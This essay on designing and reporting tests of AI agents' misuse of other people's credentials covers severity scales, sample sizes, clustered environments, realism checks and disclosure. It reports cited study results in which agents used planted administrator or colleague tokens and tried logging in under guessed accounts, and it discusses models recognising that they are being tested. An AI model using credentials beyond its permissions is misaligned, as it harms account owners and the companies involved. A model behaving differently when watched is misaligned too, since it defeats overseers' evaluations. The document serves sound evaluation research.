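The log should record attempts separately from their results, because an agent that tries an expired token has shown it is willing to use the token even though it gained no access. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), a study of agents that remember several users' passwords, distinguishes between exposure to another person's credential, use of that person's account, and changes to the account. It points out that testing only for exposure implicitly assumes the agent uses every credential it sees. *CreepScope* similarly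 records what the agent could reach, what it requested, what it received permission to do, and what it did.

A simple severity scale could assign 0 to no unauthorized access, 1 to reading harmless data, 2 to reading sensitive data, 3 to making reversible changes and 4 to causing irreversible damage. Each run should be scored by its worst single action rather than the sum, because with a sum, reading twenty harmless folders would count for more than deleting a production database. Reports should give the share of runs at each level, since an average can hide the serious cases. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) rated three coding agents from 1 to 10 on how far they exceeded their instructions. The averages were between 1.38 and 1.53 because about seven in ten runs scored 1, though a small number scored much higher.

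### What a single pass rate hides

Many tests report only the share of runs without misconduct. Suppose four agents each attempt the failing build 100 times:

| Agent | Runs where it found the token | Runs where it used the token | Pass rate | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | Unknown |
| B | 60 | 0 | 100% | Probably below 5% |
| C | 60 | 6 | 94% | 10% |
| D | 6 | 6 | 94% | 100% |

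Agent B repeatedly had access to a working token and did not use it, while Agent A never had the chance to use one. Agents C and D have the same pass rate, but D used the token every time it found it. A company with few tokens left on its laptops might see little difference between C and D, while one with tokens in every repository would have far more trouble with D than with C.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports a test of whether agents with limited permissions would use an administrator's password. The agents looked in the table that held the password in only 3 of 288 runs, and it never appeared in any output. The paper calls this a null result "about exposure, not about restraint". In 127 of the runs, the agents guessed another account name and tried to log in under it, so they weren't especially restrained.

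In the study's main set of 4,032 runs, agents saw the planted credential in 106 and used it in 24. That is 0.6% of all runs but 23% of the runs in which they saw it. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 20 of the 24 uses, and 18 were in a single task that couldn't be completed with the agent's own account, so even the 23% doesn't describe a typical agent or task. Evaluators should therefore break down results by model and task.

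The study's automatic scorer also missed four uses, because on one type of database it didn't check the account that the credential belonged to. Human reviewers should check a sample of the runs, including some that the scorer passed. Lim and Neo's reviewer agreed with the automatic judge on all ten runs checked for misuse of a colleague's credential, but on only seven of ten checked for making changes when the user had only asked a question. The judge had counted edits to comments and notes, as its instructions required, but the reviewer hadn't. Writing down such borderline cases before the test avoids this kind of disagreement.

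### How many runs are enough

An agent that occasionally misuses credentials can show no misuse in a few hundred runs. If it misuses a credential in 1% of runs, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing no misuse in 300 runs. After 300 runs without misuse, the usual 95% upper limit on the misuse rate per run is therefore about 1%. If the agent found a credential in only 50 of those runs, the upper limit on how often it misuses a credential it has found is about 6%.

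Comparing two versions takes more runs. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 3% and 6%, the formula gives about 745 runs per version. If the rates refer to willingness, these must all be runs in which the agent found a credential. If the agent finds a credential in only 5% of runs, each version would need about 14,900 runs.

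Testing four kinds of disorder makes a false positive more likely than testing one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes corrections for this. The simplest divides the 5% significance threshold by four, which raises the required sample size from 745 to about 1,060.

With only 100 runs per version, a tester would reliably detect a rise from 3% to about 14%, but not a rise from 3% to 6%, so finding no significant difference doesn't mean there is none. For this reason, Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the difference alongside the significance test.

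### Why one environment isn't enough

The 745 runs must also be independent, which they aren't if many take place in the same environment. If the token is in a file that the agent must open, it is there in every run. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per environment and ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0, runs in the same environment are no more alike than runs in different ones, and at ρ = 1 they all have the same result. With 20 runs per environment and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and 745 runs become about 2,160. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of ρ, but 0.1 is only an assumption here:

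| Runs in each environment | Design effect | Runs per version | Environments per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 745 | 745 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1,043 | 209 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 2,160 | 108 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8,120 | 81 |

The last column never falls below about 75, however many runs the tester adds. With a correlation of 0.1, a million runs in one environment carry no more information about companies in general than one run in each of ten environments. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the set represents. A million runs would measure the misuse rate in that one simulated company very precisely, but the rate might be unusually high because of where the token was placed.

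These corrections can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions tripled the uncertainty of one popular reading test. Yet *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Using the same environments for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed. Miller recommends analyzing the difference within each pair, because some of what makes an environment easy or hard then cancels out. If each environment raised or lowered the misuse rate by the same amount in both versions, about 670 runs per version would be enough instead of 2,160. This assumes that disorder has the same effect in every environment, which a test with only one environment can't show.

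The environments should also come from more than one designer. Hua and Lian had two experts choose files for the same tasks, and switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 percentage points, about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. The 6.6-point estimate is uncertain because it comes from only eight tasks. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups to work well.

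### Checking whether the disorder is realistic

The paired experiment measures the difference between two test environments. This difference is a good estimate of the realism gap only if the disordered environment resembles a real company's.

A designer can check an environment's realism by comparing it with measured distributions, such as the number of secrets on each machine. A match is weak evidence if the designer tuned the environment to produce it, as with the maximum number of logins in ADSynth. A better test is to build the environment without using a few of the measurements, then see whether it reproduces them. For example, the designer could set the number of secrets in each repository and check whether the number that end up on laptops matches the measured one. Even an environment that passes this test may lack aspects of a real company's disorder that matter but that nobody has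 measured.

Another check is to ask experienced system administrators to tell a sanitized copy of a real company from a synthetic one. If they can't, they should be right about half the time. This needs many comparisons, because 10 correct answers out of 20 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. When they spot the synthetic company, they should say what gave it away. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) has a language model give two ratings from 1 to 5, one for whether a situation could occur in practice and one for how faithfully the test reproduces it. Human experts could use the same scale. A colleague's token in an old settings file would score high on the first rating but low on the second if the token contained the word "EXAMPLE".

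Researchers also use models as judges. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions off partway and had another model continue them, simulating both the user and the computer. A judge then compared each result with other real sessions and chose the more realistic one. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original real sessions 43%, so it could hardly tell them apart. It chose sessions that a model had generated from the beginning only 29% of the time. Without the score for real sessions, 42% would look like a failure to reach 50%. But the judge read only transcripts, and a model generated the computer's replies, so the method can't show what an agent could access with a credential it found.

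Making a test more realistic doesn't always change how models behave, and when it does, the direction can vary by model. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave real system instructions, tool descriptions and code to the model that simulates the environment. Their tests' win rate in comparisons with real sessions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the tested models cheated didn't change significantly. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) made simulated tests more realistic, and scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models but fell for GPT-5.5. Testers therefore can't correct a result from an unrealistic test by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

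Ahlqvist and colleagues also interpret the share of runs in which a model mentions a test as a lower bound on evaluation awareness. Asking the model to pick out the test from a pair of transcripts gives something closer to an upper bound, since the model may be able to tell the difference when asked without having thought about it during the task.

The most convincing check on a sandbox test is whether its results match logs from deployment. Misuse may be too rare to compare directly, but the events that lead to it are more common. A company can compare how often agents encounter login errors, how many files they open and how often those files contain secrets in the sandbox and in deployment. The tester can then use how often these events occur in deployment to estimate how many incidents to expect. However, logs show that an agent used a colleague's token, but often not whether the colleague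 had agreed.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One benchmark meant to measure bias ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did, so it may partly measure reasoning. A test of credential misuse could have the same problem if the models that score worst are simply the best at finding secrets. Scoring secrets seen and secrets used separately helps to reveal this. Checking it fully would require running several independent tests of willingness to misuse credentials on many models, and few such tests exist.

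Official guidance offers limited help so far. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, reflect the conditions of real use and check automatic scores against human judgments. This advice applies here, but the document excludes tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

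### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to judge the result and repeat the test:

- the model version, its instructions and tools, and which safeguards were on
- the kind of company and job that the environment represents, and the source of each target
- the number of secrets, the share that work, their ages and copies, and the amount of each other kind of disorder
- the number of environments, who built them, and the number of runs in each
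- all six scores for every version, with confidence intervals that allow for grouped runs
- the number of runs in which the agent found a secret it wasn't allowed to use
- the rules for what counted as authorized, and how often human reviewers agreed with the scorer
- the results of the realism checks, including the ones the environment failed
- how often the agent mentioned a test
- any excluded runs, changes during the test and contact with outside systems
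- which comparisons the tester chose in advance

Transcripts help with several of these items. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to search transcripts for faults in a test, such as agents that cheated.

Suppose a tester runs an agent 20 times in each of 108 disordered environments. It finds the colleague's token in 1,080 of the 2,160 runs, ten in each environment, and uses it in 43. The results would support this claim:

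> In simulated software companies of about 50 people, with its normal safeguards on, the agent used a colleague's token without permission in 4% of the runs where it found one (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 5.6%, assuming a within-environment correlation of 0.1).

They would not support this one, although 98% of the runs passed:

> The agent respects access limits 98% of the time in real companies.

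In half of the runs, the agent never found the token and so had no opportunity to misuse it. None of the runs took place in a real company.
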